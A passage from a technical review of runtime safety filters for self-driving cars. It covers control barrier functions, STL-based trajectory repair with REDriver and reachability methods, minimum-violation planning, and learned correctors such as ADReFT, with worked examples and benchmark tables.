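| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Low-speed infraction | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Some of these differences are based on few collisions. Over 300 runs, pedestrian collisions fell from about 19 to 9 and vehicle collisions from about 14 to 10. The unguarded results came from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves, so chance differences between runs may also have contributed. The fall in collisions with fixed objects, from about 45 to 23, is more convincing.

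The guard also made TFv6 less sensitive to unfamiliar scenes. Without the guard, the harmonic mean of its two scores was 18.4% lower on unfamiliar scenes than on familiar ones; with it, the drop was 9.8%. The drop was smaller partly because TFv6 scored lower on familiar scenes with the guard. Measured from the unguarded score on familiar scenes, the drop with the guard would be 12.1%.

#### The complaint about the metric

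Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that Driving Score scores a safety guard unfairly because it treats a collision and a stalled route as similar failures. On unfamiliar scenes, the guard mostly replaced collisions with delays, which raised Success Rate by 15% but Driving Score by only 0.6%, both in relative terms. They want benchmarks to distinguish cautious stops from crashes.

This request is reasonable, since hitting a pedestrian is much worse than arriving late. But the metric doesn't explain all the losses. On Bench2Drive, Success Rate also fell, and the share of failed routes rose from 1.0% to 5.2%. The guard was interfering with driving that had previously succeeded. Projection changes each command as little as possible, so the rules must have been stricter than safety required. Success Rate can also miss slow driving. The guarded car succeeded on 81.3% of unfamiliar routes and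 drove too slowly on 92.0%, so many successful routes must have included a low-speed infraction.

Sometimes the guard cannot usefully correct a command. In one example, the network planned a path around an obstacle and into the oncoming lane. The guard blocked the unsafe command and stopped the car, which then ran out of time. Finding another route around the obstacle would have required changing the whole trajectory.

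### Control barrier functions

The guard's rules limit the command according to the current distance and speed. Control barrier functions limit how fast the safety margin may shrink. They start with a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that a safe command must satisfy:

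```
rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)
```

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. A common choice is α(h) = γ·h, where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall ever more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. If noise or a modelling error has already made the state unsafe, the condition requires h to rise, which brings the system back towards safety.

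For cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τ·v, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, v is the car's speed and τ is the minimum following time. If the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, D changes at the rate v_lead − v, and v changes at the rate of the acceleration a. The condition then becomes a limit on a:

```
(v_lead − v) − τ·a ≥ −γ·h
a ≤ (v_lead − v + γ·h) / τ
```

The next table uses a car at 15 m/s behind a vehicle at 10 m/s, with τ = 1.5 seconds and γ = 1 per second.

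| Gap (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| 27.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.5 | −1.7 |
| 22.5 | 0 | −3.3 |

If the planner outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter allows it at 30 metres but at 25 metres replaces it with braking at 1.7 m/s². A quadratic program finds the nearest permitted command, as it does for the guard.

#### The gradient it needs

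The filter calculates the rate of change of h by multiplying the gradient of h by the rates of change in the vehicle model. In the cruise-control example, h rises by 1 for each extra metre of gap and falls by τ for each extra metre per second of speed, so its gradient has components 1 and −τ. Because the filter uses this gradient, h must be differentiable. The standard method also requires a vehicle model in which the command enters linearly.

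*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) presents a software toolkit that automatically calculates derivatives for the safety limits, the vehicle model and, for some filters, a backup controller. It does not calculate them for the main controller.

Some safety rules need more than one derivative. If h is the distance to the vehicle ahead minus 10 metres, its rate of change is v_lead − v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter has no command to limit. Engineers therefore use extended barrier functions that also include the second derivative of h.

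#### Limits of the guarantee

A function can describe safe states correctly and still require a command that the car cannot carry out. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary lorry 45 metres away. With τ = 1.5, h is zero, so the state counts as safe. But the filter would require braking at 20 m/s², roughly twice what a good car can manage on a dry road. The guarantee holds only if an achievable command satisfies the condition in every state that counts as safe.

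One solution is to simulate an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define h as the smallest safety margin during it. This accounts for the car's actual braking ability. However, the filter then needs the gradient of a simulation, and Ames and colleagues warn that approximating this gradient becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows.

Another option is to let the filter violate the condition at a penalty, so that the quadratic program always has a solution, though that solution may be unsafe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) does this with a barrier function learned by a neural network.

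Even without this relaxation, a barrier may protect the car only from the nearest danger. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) corrects a learned steering command using the shortest LiDAR distance to a wall, and describes the guarantee as local and instantaneous. Steering away from the nearest wall does not ensure that the car is slow enough for the next corner. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) states that classical barrier filters assume that the car perceives its surroundings completely, and that they can change the command abruptly when the limit becomes active.

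### Choosing how cautious to be

The constant γ determines how early a filter intervenes. In the cruise-control example, the filter allows acceleration of up to 1.7 m/s² at 30 metres when γ is 1, but requires braking of at least 0.8 m/s² when γ is 0.5. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) tested whether a filter could adjust γ during driving.

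They put a barrier filter around a learned controller for a small simulated race car. The filter calculated the clearance along three emergency stops, with the wheels straight, fully left or fully right, and used the largest as h. In this version, γ is the largest fraction of h that the car may lose in one step. One filter used a cautious γ of 0.08 and another a permissive 0.55. A third varied γ between these values according to how unfamiliar the LiDAR scans looked, which it could measure without access to the controller's internals.

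The researchers then reduced the track's grip without updating the filter, so its vehicle model was wrong. Each version drove 60 laps in each condition.

| Filter | Laps completed with normal grip | Lap time (s) | Laps completed with low grip | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 23.6 | 0 | none |
| Cautious | 60 | 31.4 | 60 | 31.3 |
| Permissive | 60 | 30.4 | 48 | 31.9 |
| Variable | 60 | 30.2 | 60 | 30.8 |

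With normal grip, every filter prevented all crashes, so extra caution only made laps slower. With low grip, the permissive filter crashed on 10 laps and ran out of time on two. The variable filter completed every lap and was slightly faster than the cautious one.

This success depended on a coincidence. The filter could not detect the loss of grip, but it became more cautious in sharp corners because the controller had not trained on them, and grip mattered most there. It might treat a familiar corner covered in ice as normal. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary.

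### Sampling instead of gradients

Barrier functions are awkward to combine with STL formulas, because the robustness degree uses minimums and maximums, which have corners where the derivative is undefined. A common remedy is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation:

```
smooth minimum of h₁ and h₂ = −ln(exp(−h₁) + exp(−h₂))
```

For margins of 2 and 3, the approximation gives 1.69 instead of 2. It is conservative, sometimes too much so. For two margins of 0.5, it gives −0.19, so a safe state counts as unsafe.

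Sampling avoids the problem. A controller can try many command sequences in a vehicle model and score each result, which requires only the value of the robustness degree. The best-known method of this kind is model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, describe its steps:

1. Add random changes to the current command sequence to create many alternatives.
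2. Simulate each alternative with the vehicle model.
3. Give each one a cost J, which can include a penalty for breaking the STL formula.
4. Average the sequences, giving each a weight of exp(−(J − lowest J) / λ).
5. Send the first command of the average and repeat.

The constant λ controls how much more weight low-cost sequences get in the average. Suppose the controller tries accelerations of 0, −2 and −4 m/s² with costs of 6, 2 and 1. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.007, 0.37 and 1, and the weighted average is about −3.4 m/s².

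Averaging can also produce an unsafe command from safe ones. If steering left and steering right both avoid an obstacle equally well, averaging them steers the vehicle straight into it. Zhao and colleagues therefore project the averaged command onto a barrier condition, which again requires gradients of the barrier and the vehicle model.

They compared this combination with pure sampling on four simulated tasks for a Mars rover. With limits on the rover's commands, the combined method satisfied the STL formula in every completed trial, although one of the 80 trials stopped because no permitted command existed. A version that used the robustness degree only as a cost succeeded in 55% to 100% of trials, depending on the task. That version took 91 to 1,061 seconds to plan a 10-second mission, while the combined method took 5 to 18. The combined method was therefore still too slow for real time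 on the hardest task, and it has no strict guarantee because it approximates the barrier condition with a straight line.

For road driving, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use sampling to choose which rule to break when a car cannot satisfy them all. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority, then making progress, then staying in the lane. The method divides each violation into levels and compares the most important rule first:

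| Manoeuvre | Collision level | Lack-of-progress level | Lane violation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass without returning fully | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stay in the lane without colliding | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane and collide | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Passing and returning is the best choice because it avoids a collision and makes good progress with the smallest lane violation. The levels also stop a trivial difference in one rule from overriding a large difference in the next. For instance, exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h and exceeding it by 1 km/h can count as the same level.

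A projecting guard that always applies the strictest limit would leave the car waiting behind the broken-down vehicle. Sampling can find a way around it, but only if a sample comes close enough to a good manoeuvre. Halder and colleagues note that sampling methods are generally only probabilistically complete, meaning that their chance of finding a solution, if one exists, approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but a controller on the road has to stop sampling when the next command is due.

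## Repairing the planned trajectory

In trajectory repair, an enforcer placed after the planner can change a later part of the plan before the car gets there, while keeping as much of the original plan as it can. By contrast, a guard that corrects one command at a time can stop a car behind an obstacle but cannot plan a way around it.

In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) argue for repairing a trajectory rather than planning again from scratch, because repair usually takes less computation and a car that keeps changing its whole plan is harder for other road users to predict. Their method uses a vehicle model and takes about 114 milliseconds per repair on average. REDriver takes about 2 milliseconds but does not model how the car moves.

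### How REDriver changes a plan

Sun and colleagues describe the aim of a repair as making this ratio as large as possible:

```
(score after repair − score before repair) / size of the change to plan and commands
```

The score is the robustness degree of the traffic law. REDriver doesn't maximise the ratio directly, but looks for a single change that should raise the score efficiently:

1. It scores the first point of the plan, then the first two points, and so on, until the score falls below a threshold θ. This gives the earliest risky moment.
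2. It calculates the gradient of the score with respect to each variable at that moment, such as the car's speed or its distance to the stop line.
3. It picks the variable with the largest gradient, positive or negative, from those the car can control.
4. It changes that variable by (θ − score) / gradient, which would bring the score to θ if the gradient stayed constant.
5. If the score falls instead, it halves the change and tries again until the score rises.

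The controllable variables are speed, acceleration, direction, lane and the distances to things such as stop lines. The colour of a traffic light also affects the score, but the car can't change it. To change a distance, REDriver searches for a nearby road position that gives the desired value and moves the planned point there.

The halving step is necessary because a gradient describes only how small changes affect the score. Suppose the speed must stay between 10 and 100, and the car is travelling at 8. The score is −2, and the gradient indicates that the speed should rise. But an increase of 95 would bring the speed to 103, where the score is −3. Half of that increase gives a speed of 55.5 and a score of 44.5.

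Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough change along the gradient always raises the score, so repeatedly halving the change eventually succeeds. This guarantee is much weaker than soundness, because a plan can score higher and still break the law. It also does not apply to the direction variable, which has only three possible values and so cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount.

In these steps, REDriver differentiates only the formula with respect to the values in the trace. It needs no derivative of Apollo's planner or controller, which remain black boxes.

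#### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

To calculate gradients, REDriver replaces the minimums and maximums in the score with smooth approximations. These include a constant a that controls the accuracy:

```
smooth maximum = (1/a) · ln(exp(a·x₁) + exp(a·x₂) + ...)
smooth minimum = −(smooth maximum of −x₁, −x₂, ...)
```

Sun and colleagues set a to 10. For two margins of 0.5, the smooth minimum is then 0.43.

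The error grows with the number of values. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) gives its upper limit as ln(N)/a for N values. With a = 10, the limit is 0.07 for two values and 0.46 for a trace of 100 moments. The latter is considerable, because the thresholds in REDriver's tests ranged from 0 to 1.2. However, REDriver uses the exact score to decide whether a plan needs repair, so the error affects only which change it makes and how large that change is.

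The smooth minimum spreads the gradient over all the values, and the smallest value gets the largest share. Under the rule "always (speed > 5)", the first four points of the red-light plan have margins of 2.01, 1.13, 0.44 and 0.09 m/s. The fourth point receives 97% of the gradient, and most of the rest goes to the third. A larger a would make the score more accurate but concentrate the gradient even more.

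*Bridging Perception and Planning* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same smoothing, with a constant of 300, to train an end-to-end planner for factory robots. Its rules exclude "not", "if-then" and "until" because these operators made the gradients too unreliable for training. REDriver can't exclude "if-then" because most traffic laws are if-then rules. Unreliable gradients do less harm in REDriver, though, because it rechecks the score after each change, so a bad gradient ruins at most one repair.

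### The red-light plan after repair

In the red-light example, the score first falls below the threshold of 10 at 6 seconds, so REDriver repairs that point. The car is then 8.15 metres from both the stop line and the junction. The formula applies only within 2 metres of either, which leaves a margin of 6.15 metres for each.

The two margins are equal, so each distance receives a gradient of 0.5. The gradient for speed is practically zero, because the speed condition is far from being met and does not affect the score at that point. REDriver therefore moves the car's planned position instead of slowing it down:

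```
change = (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres
new position at 6 s = 35.85 − 7.7 = 28.15 metres
new score up to 6 s = 6.15 + 7.7 = 13.85
```

The new score overshoots the target of 10. Each gradient of 0.5 measures the effect of changing one distance while the other stays the same, but the stop line and the junction are at the same place here, so moving the car changes both distances. The score therefore rises by 1 for each metre, and moving the point back by 3.85 metres would have been enough.

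The repaired plan is also hard to drive. REDriver leaves the neighbouring points where they were:

| Time (s) | Original position (m) | Repaired position (m) | Average speed since the previous point, original (m/s) | Average speed since the previous point, repaired (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.83 | 24.83 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 35.85 | 28.15 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 44.75 | 44.75 | 4.5 | 8.3 |

The car would have to slow almost to walking pace and then accelerate across the stop line. The planned speeds stored in the message don't change, so the plan still lists 5.09 m/s at 6 seconds, which fits neither the average of 1.7 m/s before that point nor the 8.3 m/s after it. The controller has to follow this inconsistent message, which Sun and colleagues accept as a consequence of treating the planner as a black box.

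The last point is 0.75 metres past the line on red, so the full plan still scores 0. REDriver repairs only the earliest risky moment and relies on the planner to produce a new plan soon afterwards, which REDriver then checks. The repair can help by making the car slow down earlier, but the plan REDriver sends to the controller may still contain a violation.

A real plan has hundreds of points, and moving one of them by 7.7 metres, as in this example, could easily place it behind the previous point. The actual changes were much smaller, averaging less than 1 metre across all the thresholds tested.

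### Results on Apollo 7.0

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver on Apollo 6.0 and 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator, using traffic situations that LawBreaker had generated to make Apollo break the law. Version 7.0 was the latest at the time, and current versions may behave differently. The table shows how many of 100 runs satisfied the traffic-light law at three junctions with Apollo 7.0.

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, θ = 0 | REDriver, best result | REDriver, θ = 1.0 |
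|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 (θ = 0.7 and 0.9) | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 96 (θ = 0.9) | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 (θ = 0.6) | 43 |

The large improvements at the first two junctions came mostly from correcting Apollo's excessive caution, not from making it safer. Apollo failed there because it did not drive through on green, sometimes stopping before the junction when there was enough room to cross. REDriver made it go, and the average journey at the double-lined junction fell from 71 to 45 seconds. This is good evidence that the method can enforce a complicated law, including its risky requirement to move.

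At the T-junction, heavy traffic sometimes led Apollo to issue a stop command, which takes priority over the planned trajectory, so the repaired plan had no effect. The increase from 45 to 55 passes in 100 runs could also be due to chance, particularly as 55 was the best result among the 13 thresholds tested.

#### The effect of the threshold

With a threshold of 0, REDriver acts only when it predicts an actual violation, which is sometimes too late. Small changes to the threshold can have a large effect. At the single-direction junction, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the number of passes from 24 to 85.

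The results became much worse at a threshold of 1.0. Sun and colleagues explain that many valid plans score exactly 1, so REDriver began repairing them unnecessarily. The formula's colour codes probably contribute to this, because a car crossing the line normally on green scores 1 whatever its speed. Between thresholds of 0.9 and 1.0, the share of plans that REDriver changed rose from 3.6% to 42.6% at the single-direction junction and from 7.8% to 52.1% at the T-junction.

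The best threshold was therefore just below the point where the method stopped working at two of the three junctions. Setting it slightly too high would give worse results than setting it much lower, and the method could stop working at a different threshold for another law.

#### Overhead and untested laws

Checking and repairing a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average in every test, and never more than 12 milliseconds. This was at most 6.4% of the time Apollo needed to produce the plan. Checking the control commands afterwards added almost no time.

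REDriver raised the pass rate above 50% for 7 of the 14 legal provisions in the main test. These 7 covered traffic lights, lane changes and a speed limit. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures on the other 7 to missing features in the simulator. For example, REDriver sent the command to switch on the fog lights, but the simulated car didn't execute it. The failed provisions also included rules on overtaking, turn signals and hazard signals, so the tests don't show whether REDriver can enforce them.

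### Repair with a vehicle model

Lin and colleagues also place their repair system between the planner and the controller, and it works with any planner that outputs a trajectory. It keeps the first part of the plan and calculates a new ending that the car can drive, rather than moving a single point. It uses two time values to choose where the new part begins.

The time-to-violation is the first moment at which the plan breaks the rule, or infinity if it never does. Like the robustness degree, it is computed from the parts of the formula. If a rule requires two conditions, its time-to-violation is the earlier of their times-to-violation. If either condition is enough, it is the later one, because the rule holds until both have failed.

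The time-to-comply is the latest moment, no later than the time-to-violation, at which the car can leave the original plan and still satisfy the rule. If no such moment exists, the time-to-comply is minus infinity.

In the red-light example, the time-to-violation is 8 seconds, by which point the car has crossed the line. At 6 seconds, the car is 8.15 metres from the line and travelling at 5.09 m/s. If it may brake at up to 2 m/s², it needs 6.5 metres to stop, so the time-to-comply is 6 seconds among the listed points. A repaired plan could keep the original trajectory until then and brake at 1.8 m/s², stopping about 1 metre before the line. Unlike REDriver's repair, this manoeuvre is smooth and avoids the violation.

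Branching off late preserves more of the original plan and leaves fewer points to recalculate, but it can use up the safety margin. If the calculation allowed braking at 8 m/s², the car could wait to brake until it was 1.6 metres from the line. On a surface that allowed only half that deceleration, it would stop about 1.6 metres past the line. Lin and colleagues suggest using stricter limits on the commands when calculating the time-to-comply, which would make the car react earlier.

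#### Choosing how to satisfy the rule

A traffic rule often allows several ways to comply. For instance, a car that is too close to the vehicle ahead can slow down or change lanes. Lin and colleagues choose between such options using satisfiability modulo theories, in which a logic solver selects the conditions that should be true and a second solver searches for a trajectory that makes them true.

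Before the car drives, software rewrites each rule as a combination of simpler conditions. The rule for stop signs requires the car to stand still at the line for 3 seconds before crossing. A plan satisfies the rewritten rule if at least one of these five conditions holds:

| Condition | Score in one test |
|---|---|
| The stop line was not ahead at the previous moment | −0.001 |
| The stop line stays ahead of the car | −0.968 |
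| The car has already stood at the line for 3 seconds | −0.970 |
| No stop sign applies | −1.000 |
| A traffic light controls the junction | −1.000 |

In this test, the plan broke the rule after 3 seconds. The logic solver first tried the condition with the score closest to zero, but that condition is about the past, so no manoeuvre could change it. It then tried keeping the stop line ahead of the car. The second solver found that the car could still do this by braking from 2.4 seconds, so the repaired plan stopped before the line.

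These scores have no units, which avoids comparing metres with metres per second. During preparation, Lin and colleagues simulate 1,500 future states of the car from each traffic situation. If a condition currently holds, its basic score is the share of those states in which it still holds. If the condition doesn't currently hold, the score is minus the share in which it fails. They train a statistical model to predict the scores so the car doesn't have to repeat the simulations on the road.

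#### Finding a drivable trajectory

Calculating the exact time-to-comply would mean considering every possible sequence of commands. The system instead tests a few simple manoeuvres, such as full braking, full acceleration and full steering. It finds the last moment at which each would still work and uses the latest of these. A more complicated, untested manoeuvre might allow the car to leave the plan even later.

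From that moment, the system calculates the car's reachable set, which contains the states it could reach while meeting the chosen conditions and avoiding collisions. This set is slightly too large, so it never excludes a valid trajectory. If the set becomes empty, the logic solver has to choose different conditions. Otherwise, an optimiser finds a comfortable trajectory inside the set, using a vehicle model with limits on quantities such as acceleration and jerk.

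The set is slightly too large, so the new trajectory might still break the rule. A monitor checks the trajectory again, and the system returns it only if it passes. This makes the method sound for the predicted scene and the moments checked, whereas REDriver can send a plan that still contains a violation.

A violation can still occur between sampled times. Malik tested a standard method that checks only those times on a simulated drone, and most of its trajectories broke their rules between samples. In an example with a robot, the error was only 5 millimetres, which would rarely matter on a road. But Lin and colleagues used steps of 0.2 seconds for their recorded scenes, and a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres in that time. Checking only the sampled positions could miss a brief overlap with a vehicle crossing the car's path.

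### Tests on recorded traffic and a real van

The 2025 version of Lin and colleagues' study includes tests on 150 scenes from drone recordings of German roads. In each scene, a vehicle broke a traffic rule, and the system had to repair its trajectory. The researchers compared the system with two methods that replanned the whole trajectory. One used mixed-integer optimisation, which represents logical choices as whole numbers, and the other generated many candidate trajectories and checked them one by one.

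| Method | Safe distance and speed limit repaired | Stop-line rule repaired | Priority rule repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Mixed-integer replanning | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Sampling-based replanning | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

All three methods did well on the first set of rules. The advantage of repair was much greater for the priority rule, which forbids the car from entering a junction if doing so would endanger a vehicle with right of way. In one example, the sampling planner started with 270 candidates but needed 5,508 to find a valid one, because the car was already close to the other vehicle's path. The reachable set excluded most of the useless options in advance.

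The comparison somewhat favours repair. The mixed-integer method could handle only simplified shapes, so the researchers enlarged the area where the vehicles' paths crossed, and this enlargement often left no solution. A planner that described the area more precisely might have succeeded more often.

Repair took less than 200 milliseconds in over 96% of cases. The logic solver took only 0.03 milliseconds of the average repair time, and computing the time-to-comply and the reachable set and running the final optimisation took almost all the rest. As a collision came closer, the sampling planner became slower, but repair tended to become faster because fewer trajectories remained possible.

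Branching off as late as possible made repairs faster and trajectories smoother for all the rules except the priority rule. For that rule, starting the repair from the beginning of the plan took 117 milliseconds on average, compared with 181 for late branching, and the resulting trajectories had less jerk. Lin and colleagues leave the best choice of branching time as an open problem.

Some repairs failed because the recorded vehicle was already in a position from which it could not comply. Others failed because of how the system simplifies rules. If a rule allows the car to meet either of two conditions at each moment, the simplified version generally requires it to choose one and keep to it. This can exclude a valid plan in which the car first keeps a safe distance and later moves to another lane. The researchers relax this requirement for part of the plan, but the system can still miss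 a solution that exists.

#### Driving with the repaired plan

Lin and colleagues tested individual plans on the recorded scenes. They also had a car follow repaired plans in the CARLA simulator, where it stopped correctly at a stop line and gave way before a left turn. They then installed the system in EDGAR, a research vehicle based on a Volkswagen van and running Autoware software.

The van's planner did not account for the stop-line rule, so its planned trajectories repeatedly crossed the line. The repair system stopped the van in front of the line for about 5 seconds, although the rule required only 3. The van's sensor software placed a heavy load on the computer, which slowed the cycle of planning, checking and repairing.

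Waiting two extra seconds at a stop line is harmless, but a similar delay in braking for another vehicle would be much more serious. The demonstration shows that the method can run on a real vehicle with an unmodified planner, but it involved only a simple manoeuvre at a marked line. The evidence for repairing plans in dense traffic still comes from recordings and simulation.

### When no plan satisfies every rule

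Repair works only if a lawful trajectory exists. There may be none when a broken-down vehicle blocks the only lane beside a solid line, or when another driver cuts in so closely that no safe distance is possible. If every combination of conditions fails, Lin and colleagues propose either a fail-safe trajectory or a minimum-violation plan, which breaks the rules as little as possible.

Halder and colleagues arrange these options in a sequence. The normal planner tries to satisfy every rule, and if its plan breaks one, a repair system corrects the plan. If repair also fails, a third planner looks for a minimum-violation trajectory. A human operator or an automatic checker must approve this trajectory because it deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

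#### Ranking the rules

The obvious way to apply Halder and colleagues' ranking of rules is to optimise the rules in order of importance, holding each result fixed while optimising the next. On 1,750 simulated traffic scenes with 12 ranked rules, this method found no solution in 51.3% of the scenes and took 4.9 seconds on average in the rest.

Their alternative combines the violation levels of all the rules into one number. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, collisions have levels 0 to 1, lack of progress has levels 0 to 6, and lane violations have levels 0 to 3:

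```
total = 32 · collision + 4 · lack of progress + lane violation
```

The worst lane violation adds 3, which is less than one level of progress. The worst progress and lane violations together add 27, which is less than a collision. Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane scores 5, passing without returning fully scores 6, waiting behind it scores 20, and a collision scores at least 32. A sampling controller can search for the trajectory with the lowest total. The search took 0.38 seconds on average in the 1,750 scenes.

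That is a large improvement, but the car would still need a safe plan to follow in the meantime. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real vehicle.

They also found that the ordinary robustness degree suits this task poorly because it measures only the worst moment. Once a car has crossed the lane boundary to pass an obstacle, a plan that returns promptly and one that never returns can have the same worst deviation, and so the same score. Smoothing leaves the scores almost identical. Their own measure combines the size of the violation with its duration, so a plan scores better if it returns to the lane sooner. A measure based only on duration was not enough. In a test where the car had to make way for an ambulance, it led the car off the road, and the car did not return to its lane.

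#### Deciding which rules are negotiable

A fixed ranking can be too rigid, according to Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*. They point to robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin as examples of what can happen when a car has no acceptable option and stops. Their method divides the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones, and first finds the smallest total relaxation that makes a plan possible:

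```
minimise    δ₁ + δ₂ + ...
subject to  score of each non-negotiable rule ≥ 0
            score of negotiable rule i ≥ −δᵢ, with δᵢ ≥ 0
```

The plan with the smallest violation is not always the safest. In one simulated case, the car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. Under the plan with the smallest violation, the car moves only slightly into the emergency lane, which leaves it at greater risk. A second stage therefore allows a somewhat larger violation and compares plans by the risk to each road user. It discards a plan if another has a lower risk for at least one road user and no higher risk for the others. Under the chosen plan, the car accelerates further into the emergency lane and quickly leaves the danger area.

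Wu and Lyu calculate each risk from the probability of a collision, its severity and the vulnerability of the road user. A pedestrian has a vulnerability of 0.91 and an ambulance 0.30. But the second stage never adds up the risks to different road users, so multiplying every risk to a pedestrian by 0.91 doesn't change which plans it removes. From the remaining plans, the method selects the one closest to what a normal controller would have done. The pedestrian's greater vulnerability therefore has practically no influence on the decision.

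The choice of negotiable rules is even more important. In a second case, an ambulance is behind the car and a pedestrian steps into the junction ahead. The only non-negotiable rule is to stay on the drivable area, so the rule to keep 2 metres from the pedestrian is negotiable. A developer could make the pedestrian rule non-negotiable, but then there might again be no feasible plan. A fixed ranking like Halder and colleagues' is less flexible, but it lets a regulator specify in advance that no gain in progress can justify a collision. Wu and Lyu's evidence consists of two simulated cases, and they list faster computation as future work.

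#### Changing the rule

The enforcer could also keep the plan and relax the rule. In one of Malik's examples, a robot must reach an area within 2 seconds and stay there for 8 seconds. It can travel at most 3.5 metres along each axis before the deadline, but it needs to travel 7 metres along one of them. Malik's method can't certify this task, so it extends the deadline and keeps the 8-second stay.

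The calculation took 0.23 milliseconds, compared with over a second for the standard method. The standard repair also shortened the stay to 6.2 seconds. But Malik's extension was very cautious, adding 14.6 seconds when the robot needed only 1.75 more. Malik's method also assumes that a controller can carry out the revised task.

Malik tested the method on simulated drones. For road vehicles, it might suit a delivery deadline or a time limit for completing a lane change. It would be dangerous for a rule such as "stop within three seconds at a red light", because extending that deadline would allow the car to drive through the junction before stopping.

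## Learning corrections from recorded failures

The repairs described so far require someone to state in advance what counts as unsafe, and usually how to correct it, so there is no rule for a crash that nobody foresaw. But developers who test driving software in simulators record hundreds of crashes and near misses, which can be a source of corrections. One approach uses these recordings to train a neural network that intervenes while the car is driving. Another gives them to a language model, which writes new planner rules between drives.

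### Training a corrector on failed tests

*ADReFT* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that can change a driving system's throttle and brake commands. The network's inputs are the surrounding road users, the points of the planned trajectory and the command the system is about to send. The formal definition gives each road user or trajectory point a type, position, heading, width and length. It omits speed, which a collision monitor would seem to need, although the paper mentions speed as an input elsewhere.

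The network has two outputs. A monitor gives the situation a danger score between 0 and 1, and a corrector chooses one of ten commands from 0.8 (strong throttle) to −1 (full braking). The new command replaces the original only if the danger score is above a threshold and the new command is more cautious. ADReFT can therefore slow the car but can't steer or accelerate it out of danger.

#### Coarse labels and hard braking

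A failed test shows that the car crashed, but not when its driving went wrong. Cheng and colleagues labelled a moment as dangerous if an obstacle was within 1 metre or if a crash followed within 3 seconds. In the first stage of training, they treated full braking as the correct response to every dangerous moment.

These labels are easy to produce but crude. A car travelling at 12 m/s is 36 metres from a stationary obstacle 3 seconds before hitting it. Braking at 2 m/s² would be enough at that point, but the label specifies full braking.

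The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers froze the monitor and let the corrector try milder commands in replayed tests. At each step it received this reward, minus 10 if the car crashed:

```
reward = (1 − danger score) · (1 − 0.5 · |original command − new command|)
```

If the original command is a throttle of 0.6, the rewards are:

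| Danger score | Reward for reducing the throttle to 0.2 | Reward for full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The milder command gets a much higher reward in a fairly safe situation but only a barely higher one in a dangerous situation, so avoiding the crash penalty matters most when there is danger. The danger score comes from ADReFT's own monitor, so if the monitor misses a danger, a milder command still gets a higher reward unless the car crashes.

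#### Results on 800 cases

The researchers tested ADReFT in the CARLA simulator on two driving systems, the end-to-end Roach and the modular Pylot. For each system they used 200 recorded crashes and 200 successful runs, divided equally among left turns, right turns, junction crossings, highway exits and merges from a ramp. They chose Pylot over Apollo because Pylot can run its modules in a fixed order, which makes a crash repeatable.

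The ADReFT paper compares its method with two simpler ones that it also introduces. The rule-based method intervenes when the time to collision is too short, and the anomaly-based method brakes hard when the scene looks unfamiliar.

| System | Method | Crashes prevented | Successful runs made to fail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | ADReFT | 90.5% | 5.5% | 85.0 |
| Roach | Rule-based | 58.0% | 3.0% | 55.0 |
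| Roach | Anomaly | 56.5% | 7.5% | 49.0 |
| Pylot | ADReFT | 78.5% | 2.5% | 76.0 |
| Pylot | Rule-based | 42.0% | 1.5% | 40.5 |
| Pylot | Anomaly | 34.5% | 4.5% | 30.0 |

The study's main results, repairs of 85% for Roach and 76% for Pylot, are the differences in the last column. ADReFT's advantage over the rule was largest where the rule fitted badly. In Pylot's left turns, ADReFT prevented 72.5% of crashes, compared with 5% for the rule.

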